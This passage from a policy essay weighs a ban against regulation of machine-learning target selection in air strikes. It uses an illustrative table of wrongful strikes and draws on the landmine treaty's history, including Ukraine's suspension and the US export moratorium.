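In the earlier invented example, a force working by hand made one wrongful strike, while a force with machine learning made 16 because it worked through many more nominations. Suppose strict safeguards would cut the 16 to four, and any force that disobeys a rule makes 16. The table gives the average number of wrongful strikes per force. In the last column, forces that obey the ban work through the longer list by hand and make 20 wrongful strikes, as in the earlier example.

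| Rule and share of forces that obey it | Obeying a ban means a shorter list | Obeying a ban means the same list by hand |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16 | 16 |
| Ban, 50% | 8.5 | 18 |
| Ban, 30% | 11.5 | 17.2 |
| Regulation, 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Regulation, 60% | 8.8 | 8.8 |

A ban that shortens the target list can do better than regulation even if somewhat fewer forces obey it. But if forces would strike just as many targets without the software, a ban makes things worse, and the harm grows as more forces obey it. The choice between a ban and regulation therefore depends at least as much on what armies would do without machine learning as on catching those who cheat.

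The table also treats all forces alike. Some of the heaviest users of mines stayed out of the mine ban. If the same happened with machine learning, a ban signed by most governments might cover only a small share of the world's air strikes. Regulation has this problem too, since the forces that strike most would decide how strictly to test themselves.

Breaches of a clear ban are easier to recognize and report than breaches of a testing requirement, an advantage the table leaves out. An engineer can tell that a drone is picking out people, but few people could judge whether a force had tested a model thoroughly enough. A ban on "AI tools" in targeting would be too vague to have this advantage.

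### Stigma and the incentive to cheat

A ban can also influence states that never join it. Although the United States has not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, it stopped exporting them in 1992 and renounced their use outside the Korean Peninsula in 2022. But the Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and the Trump administration reversed earlier restrictions the following year, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Still, the export moratorium lasted 32 years without inspectors or any legal duty under the treaty.

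Machine learning would be harder to stigmatise than landmines. A person who has lost a leg to a mine is visible evidence of what mines do, whereas someone killed on a model's recommendation looks like any other casualty of an air strike. The IDF insists that Lavender is only a database, which suggests that some stigma already exists. That stigma may lead armies to avoid such software, or just to describe it differently.

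The incentive to cheat is also much stronger than it was for blinding lasers. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) observes that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would help the other. Kritski and Almeida hope that fear of disaster will bring rivals to agree on limits, as it did with nuclear weapons. But fear of a neighbour can have the opposite effect, as it did when five states left the mine ban because of Russia.

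### When a party at war breaks the ban

A state's withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect after six months, unless the state is at war by then, in which case it stays bound until the war ends. This rule protects the ban when armies are most tempted to abandon it, but it also gives a threatened state a reason to leave before a war starts. The five European states left while they were at peace.

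Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can release a state from some treaties. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that Ukraine knew when it joined that the ban applies in every war. Several states sent objections to the UN, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The treaty's parties later concluded that Ukraine was still bound, according to *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. The report omits that Russia never joined the treaty and has used these mines extensively in Ukraine.

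Despite these objections, Ukraine has been producing and using mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped by drones, according to The National's summary of the campaign's 2026 report. Few governments want to punish a country for how it resists an invasion, and the same reluctance would probably protect a defender that switched on autonomous targeting. An invader that broke the ban would already face whatever sanctions other states were willing to impose.

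A ban on machine learning would also delay a violator less than the mine ban does. Finland expects to need about two years after leaving the treaty to make its first mines, which gives other governments time to change its mind. A force that had kept the software in reserve could install it in an afternoon. If it had obeyed the ban until then, it would be using the model for the first time in a war, without having tested it in the field. Under regulation, a force that dropped its safeguards would at least have earlier test results. A ban that allowed research and unarmed tests could reduce this danger, but states could also break it more quickly.
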